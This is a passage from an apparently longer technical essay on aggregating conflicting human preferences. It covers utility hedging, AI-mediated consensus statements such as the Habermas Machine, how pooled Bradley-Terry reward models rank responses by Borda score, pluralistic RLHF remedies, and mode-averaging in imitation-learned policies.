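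Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning that they take 40 times as much investment to reach the same value. An agent that maximizes the average leaves these near zero, although people may well care about some of them. So he replaces the average with the lowest value among the 105 variables that matter. When there are few stiff variables, the agent spends most of its budget on the others, which works only if none of the stiff ones matters. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that at least one matters is over 98%, and the agent has to treat all 1,005 variables as important. Armstrong considers this close to what people would want an agent to do.

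The agent spreads its budget because its utility function makes every important variable necessary and gives small amounts value. If small amounts were useless, spreading the budget could be disastrous. With no stiff variables, an even split raises each variable to about 1. If variables had no value below 5, an even split would achieve nothing, whereas concentrating the budget could raise 40 of them to 5. Armstrong also acknowledges that his example supplies the full list of variables in advance, and that producing such a list for real human values would be challenging.

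Demski agreed that a safe hedging agent needs further assumptions, but was less sure that they should be about resources. Assumptions about how the agent learns its hypotheses, and therefore how much they overlap, seemed more promising. One comment in the discussion also mentions a different rule, which raises each utility to the power of the agent's credence in it and multiplies the results. A zero under any hypothesis makes the whole product zero, so the agent never sacrifices one hypothesis completely if it can avoid doing so. In the valley, with linear utilities, the product is

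s^0.6 × (1 − s)^0.4,

where s is the reserve's share. This is highest at s = 0.6, while ordinary hedging would turn the whole valley into a reserve.

However, the product rule loses the protection that the proof established. If each use needs 70% of the land, a full reserve is worth 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, while an even split is worth 0 under both. Both products are 0, so the rule ranks a full reserve no higher than a completely useless compromise. The agent can avoid this problem by applying the rule to expected utilities and choosing a lottery for the whole valley. Chances of 0.6 and 0.4 then give a product of 0.51.

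Neither rule helps if the correct utility function is missing from the agent's hypotheses. Demski also doubts that human preferences correspond exactly to any utility function. If they don't, an outcome can do well under every hypothesis and still be bad for people. *AISC team report* (2023), from a group that followed up Demski's post, adds that the actions that look best tend to be far from those designers have good data on. The agent's choice then depends heavily on its prior beliefs, which are hard to specify. Exact calculation may also be impossible.

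Even when the hypotheses are reasonable, the estimates contain errors, and choosing the highest estimate tends to select an overestimate. In an example from the discussion, options with an estimated value above 0.99 are worth only 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner, one that corrects its systematic errors, would lower its estimates for these options and might choose one originally estimated at 0.989. Demski thinks calibration largely solves this part of the problem, but it cannot guarantee good estimates for extreme cases that the agent has rarely seen.

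### Do people value statements that lie between their views?

Whether a compromise is worth little is partly an empirical question. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tested it with political statements in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They recruited 3,211 UK participants in 746 groups across training and evaluation. Participants wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, was given a group's opinions and drafted 16 consensus statements. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, and the system returned the draft with the highest average prediction.

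The final step hedges between values with equal weights, using predicted agreement in place of utility. The language model blends opinions when it writes the drafts, but this final step does not average the texts.

About half the questions divided their group, meaning at least one person took the opposite side from the rest. On these questions, 65.6% of the system's statements were less divisive than the original proposal, and on 40.8% of these questions, everyone in the group at least slightly agreed with a statement. Participants also preferred the best machine-written statement to the best opinion by another group member 65% of the time, but this comparison is less informative because group members hadn't written their opinions as compromises.

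The statements did reflect the group's own views. In some trials the researchers secretly left out one or two people's opinions. On a seven-point scale, those people agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less than the others did, though they rated its quality about the same.

These results show that an output between opposing views can be acceptable to most or all of a group, so it need not be worth little. Averaging predicted agreement explains only part of this success. In the researchers' statistical model, choosing the best of 16 drafts improved agreement by 0.12 over taking a single draft from the same fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning improved agreement by 0.40 over a model that saw only three examples. The rule for combining the predictions did not seem to matter. Maximizing their product or the lowest prediction, instead of their average, made no reliable difference to either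 the average or the lowest agreement. This is probably because few drafts required a difficult choice between one person's approval and another's.

A randomly chosen example shows how a statement can win agreement. Asked whether to lower speed limits, one person wanted lower limits because of pollution and road deaths, another thought the limits were mostly fine, and a third wanted to reduce only some of the lower limits, such as those in built-up areas. The system wrote that the current limits were appropriate, that enforcement near schools should be stricter, and that people should be taught how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. This statement included several of the first person's reasons but went against that person's proposal, which is quite different from setting a speed limit halfway between the ones people wanted.

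In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the method into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The system predicts how each person would rank the drafts and uses those predictions to simulate an election. The group then ranks the leading statements and writes criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to revise it. Their experiments had 5,734 participants.

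In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a trained human mediator, a participant who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred one. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words against the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the analysis controlled for length. Outside judges found no difference in how fairly the two summarized the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

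The evidence on revisions bears more directly on the value of compromise. Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. They might have just liked the statement they saw last, so in another experiment every group wrote criticisms, but only some of the new statements took them into account. Groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher. Members' positions also moved closer together over the session, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. The same pattern appeared in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

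A well-written compromise can bring people closer to the position it describes, whereas a blurred frame has no effect on where the ball rolls. The compromise may therefore be worth more after the discussion than before. But support for the majority's position also grew, so some of the agreement may have come from minorities giving way.

### Agreement through vagueness

A statement might also win broad support by being vague. "We should regulate taxis fairly" is compatible with almost any policy, so a group that endorses it has only postponed its disagreement. Such a statement would be a closer analogue of blur than any of the examples above, because it leaves out the details people disagree about.

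Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vagueness has this effect. They measure the vagueness of a policy by asking many raters whether it permits or prohibits various specific cases. If x̄ is the average judgement on a case, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), the case scores

4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄),

and the policy's score is the average over all cases. A case that splits the raters evenly scores 1, and one that they judge 90% to 10% scores 0.36. Language models invented the cases and played the raters.

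They applied the measure to four public consultations on the Pol.is platform, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They measured support for each statement as the share of supporters in whichever of the two main camps backed it less. Vaguer statements did not reliably have more support. The researchers also scored statements that the Habermas Machine had written for groups with members on both sides of an issue. As vagueness increased, strong agreement became less common and slight agreement and neutral answers became more common, while disagreement changed only modestly.

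So the statements that got the strongest support were not the vaguest ones, which counts against the idea that the Habermas Machine succeeds by leaving out controversial points. But this evidence is only a correlation, and the analysis did not account for length or extreme language. The simulated raters correlated only moderately (0.48) with human raters, on 20 university speech policies. Even the least vague statements may leave important details open.

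Testing compromises on simulated people is a particular concern, because they may agree more often than real people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave language models the initial answers from 100 human groups and had the models discuss the same logic puzzle. In a comparison of 98 groups, the simulated ones reached full consensus more often than the human ones, by 34 percentage points in one mode of the models and 44 in another. These figures might not carry over to political questions, which, unlike logic puzzles, may have no correct answer. They are still a good reason to test compromises on real people, as Tessler and colleagues did.

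Independent evidence remains scarce. Michiel Bakker is an author of both experiments and of the study of vagueness, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models support deliberation.

Critics also question whether approval is the right measure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The same review concludes that people should also be able to trace, contest and change how a system represents their contributions. A simpler limitation is that people can easily agree with a paragraph, which can acknowledge several people's concerns at once. A government setting a single tax rate cannot do the same, so high approval for a statement does not show that people would be equally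 content with a policy halfway between the ones they wanted.

Sometimes a group does not need a single output. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method that produces a set of statements to represent a group's different views. With 100 people and five statements, each statement has to satisfy a different 20 people. Like the networks that Rupprecht and colleagues trained to give several predictions, the method avoids a forced compromise because it can give more than one answer. It works for a report on public opinion, but not for a decision that needs a single answer, such as a town's choice of speed limit for a street.

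### Which quantity to average

Whether an average makes sense also depends on which quantity you average. When a sharp edge could be at any of ten neighbouring positions, averaging the pixels gives a grey ramp, but averaging the positions gives a sharp edge in the middle. With Bishop's robot arm, averaging the joint angles made the hand miss the target, but averaging the two hand positions would have given the target, because both solutions put the hand there. A network that represents an image by learned features, such as the position of an edge, can therefore average without blurring. The result can still be wrong, because if the edge is always at one end of its range or the other, averaging the positions gives a sharp edge where no edge ever occurs.

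The same choice arises with values. Suppose half a town wants a speed limit of 20 miles per hour and half wants 40. The average speed is 30. But a mile takes 3 minutes at 20 and 1.5 minutes at 40, and the average time of 2.25 minutes corresponds to about 27 miles per hour. An average of outcomes therefore depends on how we describe them, in this case by speed or by travel time. Exact hedging avoids this problem because a given limit has the same utility under either description. The problem returns if an engineer defines utility as minus the squared distance from the ideal, because that distance depends on the description.

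A larger difference appears when a system combines people's reasons instead of their preferred actions. Suppose one resident wants a limit of 20 everywhere for safety, and 90% of that concern is about streets near schools. Another wants 40 everywhere to save time, and 90% of that concern is about main roads. If satisfaction changes steadily between the two limits, a limit of 30 everywhere gives each of them half of what they want. A limit of 20 near schools and 40 on main roads gives each of them 90%. This combination respects both people's reasons, though neither asked for it and no average of their preferred limits would produce it. An agent that hedges exactly will find it if it can set different limits on different streets. If it must set one limit for the whole town, every choice from 20 to 40 has the same average value of 0.5.

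Bakker and colleagues suggest a way to combine thousands of opinions, which would be too much text for a language model to read at once. The system would convert each opinion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and combine the embeddings directly. If it took their mean, it would again be averaging outcomes, with a learned representation in place of pixels or speeds. The result might correspond to a sensible middle position or to a statement that nobody would endorse, and the only way to find out would be to ask the people concerned.

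## Reward models fitted to people who disagree

Chatbot developers do ask people what they think, but usually only which of two responses is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which links these choices to a reward model's scores, gives the probability that people prefer response y to response z as

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and r is the score. A clear medical answer that scores 2.1 should therefore beat an evasive one that scores −0.4 in 92% of comparisons. For each comparison in the data, the training loss is

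−ln σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)).

Here the loss is 0.08 if the person picks the clear answer and 2.58 if they pick the evasive one.

The formula has no term for who made the choice, so a pooled fit treats all disagreement as noise around one shared set of scores. If 40% of raters pick the evasive answer, even if they do so deliberately, the fitted gap between the two scores just shrinks from 2.5 to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

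*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when raters fall into groups with different preferences, minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the forward KL divergence from the mixture of the groups' preferences to the single model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adds that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several. A pooled reward model therefore combines a mass-covering objective with a model too simple for its data, the same combination that put a single bell curve between two peaks. But the fit compromises between the groups' choice probabilities, so the highest-scoring response need not be a compromise between the responses they like.

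### Why the pooled fit follows the Borda score

If developers had unlimited comparisons and the model could give each response any score, the fitted model would rank responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century.

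The proof that Halpern and colleagues give takes only a few lines. If r(y) rises slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the average, over rivals z, of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z),

where P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. At the best fit this average must be zero, so

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y ≻ z) = Borda score of y.

In other words, the model matches each response's predicted win rate to its actual win rate. The predicted rate always goes up when r(y) goes up, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score. (A response that beats every rival unanimously is an exception, because its score would grow without limit.)

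Halpern and colleagues trace the identity back to Zermelo, and note that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2023. Earlier authors had assumed that one Bradley-Terry model generated all the choices. The proof doesn't need that assumption, so the result also holds when people want different things. In that case a response scores well if most people find it better than most alternatives, even if few love it, while a divisive response loses points with everyone who dislikes it. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint about Borda's rule, that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

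### Four answers and two groups

Suppose people ask a chatbot what to do with the river valley. It can argue for the reserve (A), argue for the farm (B), set out both cases without choosing (M), or decline to discuss the question (C). Group 1, with 60% of the people, ranks these answers A, M, C, B from best to worst. Group 2, with the other 40%, ranks them B, M, C, A. Each group values its first choice at 10, its second at 1, its third at 0.5 and its last at 0.

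| Answer | Rank in group 1 (60%) | Rank in group 2 (40%) | Borda score | Fitted reward | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (both cases) | 2nd | 2nd | 0.67 | 0.54 | 1 |
| A (reserve) | 1st | 4th | 0.60 | 0.32 | 6 |
| B (farm) | 4th | 1st | 0.40 | −0.32 | 4 |
| C (declines) | 3rd | 3rd | 0.33 | −0.54 | 0.5 |

M has the highest reward although nobody ranks it first. Group 2 prefers it to A, group 1 prefers it to B, and everyone prefers it to C, so its average win rate is (0.4 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.67. A wins 60% of its comparisons against every rival. The fitted rewards imply that 55% of people prefer M to A, when 60% actually prefer A to M. This error occurs because M's unanimous win over C raises its reward, while group 2 ranks A below C.

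M is a poor choice by average value. If M replaces A, group 1 loses nine units and group 2 gains only one. An agent that averaged the utilities exactly would pick A, since M is worth little to anybody. The reward model cannot do this because the comparisons record only the order of the numbers 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.

M can be the best answer by far, though. If each group instead valued its answers at 10, 9, 0.5 and 0, every comparison would come out the same, but M would average 9 and A would still average 6. No method that uses only these comparisons can choose correctly in both cases, so the error comes partly from the data and not only from the Bradley-Terry loss.

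The winner also depends on the size of the majority. M's Borda score is two-thirds however large the groups are, because it gains against B whatever it loses against A. A's score equals group 1's share of the population, so A wins once that share passes two-thirds. Developers can also change the winner from the compromise, M, to the majority's favourite, A, by preprocessing the labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many well-known systems reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority vote before training. Fitting a reward to those labels ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority contest, which is known as the Copeland rule. A beats all three rivals with 60% of the vote, so it comes first, as it would with any share above one half.

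### Averaging after the strengths are gone

The general form of the problem is easy to write down. If person i gives response y the value rᵢ(y), the pooled data show

P(y ≻ z) = average over people of F(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(z)),

where F turns a difference in value into a probability of choosing y. For people who always choose what they prefer, F is a step from 0 to 1, so a difference of 9 counts exactly as much as a difference of 1. For people who follow the Bradley-Terry model, F is the S-shaped curve σ, which flattens large differences and leaves small ones almost intact. Halpern and colleagues point out that unless F is a straight line, two populations can give identical comparisons and yet differ in which response has the higher average value. Value hedging averages the utilities themselves, whereas a pooled reward model averages them after F has compressed them.

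Shirali and colleagues illustrate the effect with summaries of a text. One-third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value long at 0, medium at 1 and short at 4. The last third value medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium has the highest Borda score, though it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons against each alternative. The example shows that the ranking can be wrong, but not that the model would strongly favour medium summaries.

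Shirali and colleagues also applied the method to a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase, with four options from very likely to not at all likely. They split the respondents by political leaning, estimated a reward for each option in each group, and ranked the options by Borda score and by average reward. The third option had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third. The fourth option, which Republicans ranked first, had the highest average reward. The survey is real, but its respondents did not compare chatbot responses, and the rewards come from a model of how people choose survey answers.

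Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Gölz and colleagues that measures the loss as the best attainable average value divided by the average value of the chosen response. This ratio is 6 in the four-answer example. Suppose that values run from 0 to 1 and that people follow a Bradley-Terry model with a parameter η that is higher when they choose more consistently. In the worst case, the ratio for the response with the highest Borda score grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². Any rule that uses a single comparison from each person has a worst-case ratio of about η/2 or more, so much of the loss would remain even if developers replaced the Borda ranking with the best possible rule.

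### The choice of rivals changes the winner

Borda scores also depend on which responses the raters see. If the chatbot never produces answer C, which almost nobody wants, M loses its unanimous win. Its score falls to (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5, while A stays at 0.6 and takes first place. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which raising the share of comparisons that involve a third response from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse the order of the other two. More data would not help, since they already assume an unlimited number of comparisons.

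Paraphrases have a similar effect. Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. If raters also saw three paraphrases of A and were indifferent between the versions, M would be compared with four versions of A. M's Borda score would drop to 0.53 and each version of A would score 0.55, so A would now win even though no rater's opinion had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. This keeps the rewards stable when near-copies are added, but developers must first decide how to measure the similarity of two responses.

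All of this assumes that the model can give each response any score. In that idealized case, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward. A real reward model scores every response with the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues explain that this guarantee can then fail. A crude example is a reward model that can use only the length of a response. If everyone ranks a 200-word answer first, a 100-word one second, a 150-word one third and a 50-word one last, longer answers win five of the six comparisons. The model therefore learns to reward length and scores the 150-word answer above the 100-word one, even though everyone prefers the shorter one.

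Ge and colleagues proved that such reversals can occur for rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, under the Bradley-Terry loss and many others. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models. Both results are existence proofs, so they don't show how often reversals happen in practice. Still, this failure is worse than the choice of M, and it never happens under exact hedging.

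### A maze with two goals

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct experimental test, and explicitly compares the pooled reward to imitation learning that averages separate modes. In one of its simulated tasks, users guide a small agent through a maze to one of two goals, depending on which colour they prefer, but the comparisons don't record which kind of user made them. The pooled reward model averaged the two preferences, and the policy trained on it went to a wrong goal that satisfied neither group. When the reward model also received a variable describing the user, it recovered both preferences, and the policy reached the right goal about as often as one trained with the true rewards.

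This is the closest match in these experiments to steering into the obstacle. But the same pooled method failed differently when a robot arm had to put a box in one of two places on a table. The policies trained on a pooled reward chose a place at random rather than putting the box halfway between the two. A reward averaged over two groups need not peak in the middle, and how a policy trained on it behaves depends on the task and the training method.

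Poddar and colleagues then tested reward models for text. They used a public dataset that rates responses on several qualities to simulate two users, one who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always prefers the more honest one. A pooled reward model built on the small language model GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of their choices, and a model with a user variable predicted 74.8%. With the larger Llama 2 7B, the figures were 47.2% and 76.4%.

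Pooling scored low almost entirely because the researchers removed the pairs on which the users agreed or had no preference. When two equally common users disagree about a pair, any single score is right for one and wrong for the other, so no pooled model could do much better than 50%. The experiment shows that a few comparisons are enough to tell the users apart, but not how much a pooled model loses on ordinary data, where people often agree. With four simulated users, whose preferences overlapped more, the gap was smaller, at 53.5% against 61.5%.

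### When the pooled model follows the majority

In other experiments the pooled model sided with the larger group. Poddar and colleagues created a dataset about pets with two types of simulated user, one more common than the other, who agree on the best and worst animal but rank the middle two in opposite orders. The pooled model scored 94.9% on the full dataset but only 63.3% on the pairs on which the users disagreed, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see little reason to worry. The model with a user variable scored 100% on both.

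The Borda result explains why pooling sometimes favours a compromise and sometimes the majority's preferred answer. M can win only if raters see an answer like M and there are also answers that both groups rank below it. When the data contain just two kinds of answer, the Borda score reduces to a majority vote.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured how quickly a single reward model's agreement with a minority falls as the minority's share of raters shrinks. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with conflicting preferences and varied how many raters came from each group. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with each group's choices.

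| Majority to minority raters | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurs as the ratio of majority to minority goes from 1:1 to 2:1. At 2:1, the model predicts the minority's choices no better than a coin toss, and at higher ratios it does worse. The majority gains about 6 points between 1:1 and 2:1 and nothing after that. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far a single-reward policy falls short of the best policy for a given group. The bound is proportional to the share of raters outside the group, multiplied by a measure of how unusual the group's preferences are. They call this an impossibility result, but it applies to fully satisfying every group with one policy, which no method could do when groups want incompatible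 things.

A smaller study calls for more caution. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled reward model agreed with 46.9% of the raters' choices, and three separate models agreed with 67.9%. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the pooled model's failures to a dominant majority group. But they assigned 20 raters to each group, so no group was a majority, and something else must explain why agreement was 56.2% for one group and about 41% for the other two. Their reward model was also a simple logistic regression trained on comparisons from only 20 prompts.

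### Evidence from real raters

Simulated raters are convenient because researchers know exactly what each one wants, but simulating them also guarantees the neat groups that the remedies are designed to find. Two studies from 2026 used human raters.

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to walk and run using comparisons from 100 crowdsourced raters. Their reward model has four "experts", which each produce a reward, and a gating network that mixes the four rewards according to the movement being evaluated. Robots trained with this model averaged 84.3 on a standard performance scale across six tasks, compared with 77.4 for robots trained with an otherwise identical model that had one expert. Adding a second expert accounted for 4.2 points of the 6.9-point improvement.

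The researchers also varied the number of raters while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With 10 raters, one expert did about as well as four. When there were 100 raters, the single-expert model did much worse than it had with 10, while the four-expert model's performance hardly changed. Extra experts helped little on tasks where raters seemed to apply the same standard, and on one such task, opening a door, the success rate fell from 80.8% to 74.7%.

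This pattern fits the idea that a single reward works less well when people judge by different criteria. However, a larger pool of raters also makes more careless errors, and some of the experts' benefit may come from handling those. The gating network receives only the movement as input, so two people who disagree about the same movement still get one blended reward. The score measures how well the robot performs the task, not whether each rater would be satisfied with it.

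Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked how often people need a single winning response. They gave 20 participants in Malaysia prompts on locally contested subjects, such as whether the country's independence dates from 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Each prompt came with three responses from language models, and participants could accept as many as they liked. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people.

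Chua and colleagues conclude that picking one winner discards answers that people consider valid. The figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each judgement had independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. The result mainly shows that the participants were generous, and the researchers did not train a reward model. But the result does suggest that many people can find a response quite acceptable even when it isn't their favourite. That would make their values closer to 10, 9, 0.5 and 0 than to 10, 1, 0.5 and 0, and a ranking that favours M would then do little harm. A developer can't tell which case applies from forced choices between two responses. Asking people whether each response is acceptable takes little effort and would help to distinguish the two cases.

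### Inferring who is asking

If one reward cannot fit everybody, a developer can try to work out what each user wants. Poddar and colleagues do this with two networks. The first takes a few comparisons from one person and outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that summarizes that person's preferences. The second is a reward model that takes those numbers as an extra input. The two train together, so the summary learns to capture whatever helps predict the person's other choices. In the text experiments, the summaries of the two simulated users formed separate clusters, although the networks received no labels identifying the users.

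The method needs data in which several comparisons are known to come from the same rater, and each new user must first answer some questions (two to eight in the text experiments). The researchers could halve the number needed in their control tasks by choosing the most informative questions. Shirali and colleagues note that personalization is not always desirable, because a shared notion of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste, and that a system often cannot identify a user's type.

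The scale of the rewards is a less obvious difficulty. A comparison constrains only the difference between two scores, and Poddar and colleagues found that different users' rewards had very different scales, which disrupted the training of a shared policy. They replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that outcome to a randomly chosen one. This is again a Borda score, but it is calculated separately for each user, so it no longer averages over people who disagree. It puts every user's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, however strongly the user feels, much as Lockhart's rule does for moral theories.

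### Several rewards, one answer

Chakraborty and colleagues learn a complete reward model for each group. They assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refit each model to its own raters, and repeat the two steps. With two simulated groups, every rater was in the right group after four rounds. The developer must choose the number of groups in advance, and real people may not divide so cleanly.

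In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of a small set of learned reward functions that everyone shares. Adding a person then requires estimating only a few weights, and Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough. To choose a response, a "jury" of these personal rewards ranks the candidates and a voting rule picks the winner. The voting rule is an explicit choice that can change the result. In the four-answer example, Borda's rule would pick M, while the three other rules that Freedman compares (instant runoff, Copeland and plurality) would all pick A. The method requires more computation for each response, because the system has to generate several candidates and rank them under every personal reward. So far Freedman has tested it only on simulated raters, designed to represent the values of different centuries.

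A third option, used by Chakraborty and colleagues, is to protect the worst-off group by training the policy to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards. In one set of tests, GPT-4 judged answers by each group's preferences, and the win rate was how often it chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. Training on a single reward with a 10:1 majority gave win rates of 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. Protecting the worst-off group gave 57.5% and 60.0%. In the other comparisons, the majority's win rate was sometimes about a point lower, which is too small a difference to interpret with 50 test prompts. The two groups' preferences were evidently compatible enough for one model to serve both. When they aren't, this rule can greatly reduce the majority's reward. In the four-answer example, it would choose A or B with equal probability, giving each group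 an average of 5 and lowering the overall average from 6 to 5.

### Which aggregations the data can support

Shirali and colleagues identified a deeper problem with the rule for protecting the worst-off. Suppose we add 20 to all of group 2's values, so that it values B at 30, M at 21, C at 20.5 and A at 20. This changes none of group 2's comparisons between options, but group 1 is now always the worse off, so the rule picks A every time instead of tossing a coin. We can't tell from the data which version is right, so the data don't determine what the rule should do.

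Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only an affine aggregation, which is a weighted sum of the groups' rewards plus a constant, gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Adding 20 to group 2's values raises the weighted sum by the same 8 points for every answer, so A still comes first. The theorem rules out both protecting the worst-off group and multiplying the groups' rewards. Among weighted sums, Shirali and colleagues regard the plain average over users as the natural choice, since any other would count some people more than others.

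The theorem shows that comparisons alone cannot support the rule of protecting the worst-off, though the rule may still be right. A developer could use it after fixing a zero point for each group, for instance by assuming that both groups find a refusal to answer equally bad, but would have to defend that assumption.

The average relies on its own assumption that a unit of reward means the same thing for everyone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of one unit always means that a person picks the better response 73% of the time. If group 1 reads more carefully and wavers less, its estimated rewards will be further apart and it will have more influence over the average. The choices of people who never waver, like those in the four-answer example, don't reveal how strong their preferences are. Learning a separate reward for each group would show that group 1 wants A and group 2 wants B, but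 not whether M is worth 1 or 9 to them. Halpern and colleagues mention response times as one possible source of this information, because how long someone takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel.

Shirali and colleagues show that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, even when Bradley-Terry holds for each type of user. Knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person allows a partial correction. Training a separate reward model for each type solves the problem, but every extra model requires more training and storage. Many developers would rather avoid reward models and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues found a loss that does this correctly if every type of user has judged every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. They also proved that any correct loss of this kind must discard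 the pairs on which types disagree.

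## Policies trained on mixed demonstrations or a pooled reward

Developers can train a policy to copy what people do or train it on a pooled reward. When people disagree, the two methods go wrong in different ways. A policy that copies may average people's actions or reproduce each one in proportion to how often people take it, depending on the form of its output. Pooling the reward averages the scores before the policy is trained, and the policy then puts most of its probability on the highest-scoring answer.

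### Robots that copy several demonstrators

If some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy trained by behaviour cloning with squared error steers between the two routes and hits the obstacle. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) proposed using a diffusion model to generate the robot's actions. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so the robot can pass on the left in some runs and on the right in others. The paper presents this ability to represent several modes as one of the method's advantages, and *Hyper-DP3* (2026) still describes mode-averaging as the basic weakness that diffusion policies fix.

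Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested whether this explains the success of generative policies. They suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair because the generative policies also had better network designs. So they trained the same networks with squared-error regression and compared the resulting policies with the generative ones on 28 benchmarks. Success rates were about equal on most tasks. The generative policies led by more than 5% on only a handful, all of them high-precision tasks such as inserting one part into another.

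They then looked for separate modes in the generative policies. They sampled many actions in situations where two choices were about equally good, such as pushing a T-shaped block from a point on its axis of symmetry, and found a single cluster each time. They also averaged 64 sampled actions and had the robot carry out the mean. If the samples had been split between left and right, averaging would have ruined the policy, but success fell only from 97% to 95% on block pushing and from 80% to 76% on tool hanging.

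In a third test, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with ones from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. The generative policy's lead over regression shrank from 20 percentage points (78% against 58%) to 8 (72% against 64%). They stress that a lead remained, but more than half of the original lead disappeared. Variation between demonstrations may therefore explain a good part of that lead, unless the new demonstrations were also easier to copy in other ways.

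Pan and colleagues attribute the missing modes to the fact that a robot observes many quantities at once and learns from few demonstrations, so the data rarely show two conflicting actions in nearly the same situation. If the demonstrators who started slightly to the left all passed an obstacle on the left, a network can learn to switch sharply from one route to the other, and regression learns this as well as a generative policy does. In a simulated kitchen where demonstrators did the chores in different orders, both kinds of policy produced a similar variety of orders. Pan and colleagues agree that regression collapses to the middle when the same situation leads to two different actions. However, this failure is less common in standard robot benchmarks than its prominence in the literature suggests.

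They attribute the advantage of generative policies to refining an action in several supervised steps, with some noise added during training. To test this, they built a two-step policy. The first step predicts an action by regression, and the second learns to recover demonstrated actions from slightly noisy versions. On the hardest of four sets of tasks in one benchmark, the two-step policy succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a ten-step generative policy and 78.0% for regression.

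In principle, this two-step policy could avoid the obstacle in the example with routes at +3 and −3. Its first step would give 0.6, and its second would treat 0.6 as a noisy version of a demonstrated action, which is far more likely to be +3 than −3. But no training input would have been near 0.6, so a real network might return a value between the two routes.

### Language models that copy several writers

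A language model needs such a correction less, because it outputs a probability for every possible next token. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a whole response as the product of its token probabilities, each depending on the tokens before it. Fine-tuning on demonstrations maximizes the probability of the demonstrated responses.

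Suppose 60% of the demonstrations argue for turning the river valley into a reserve and 40% argue for farmland. A well-trained model will start about 60% of its answers by arguing for the reserve and the rest by arguing for farmland. Once an answer has started, its earlier tokens make it likely to continue on the same side. The model is unlikely to recommend making 60% of the valley a reserve, because no demonstration did.

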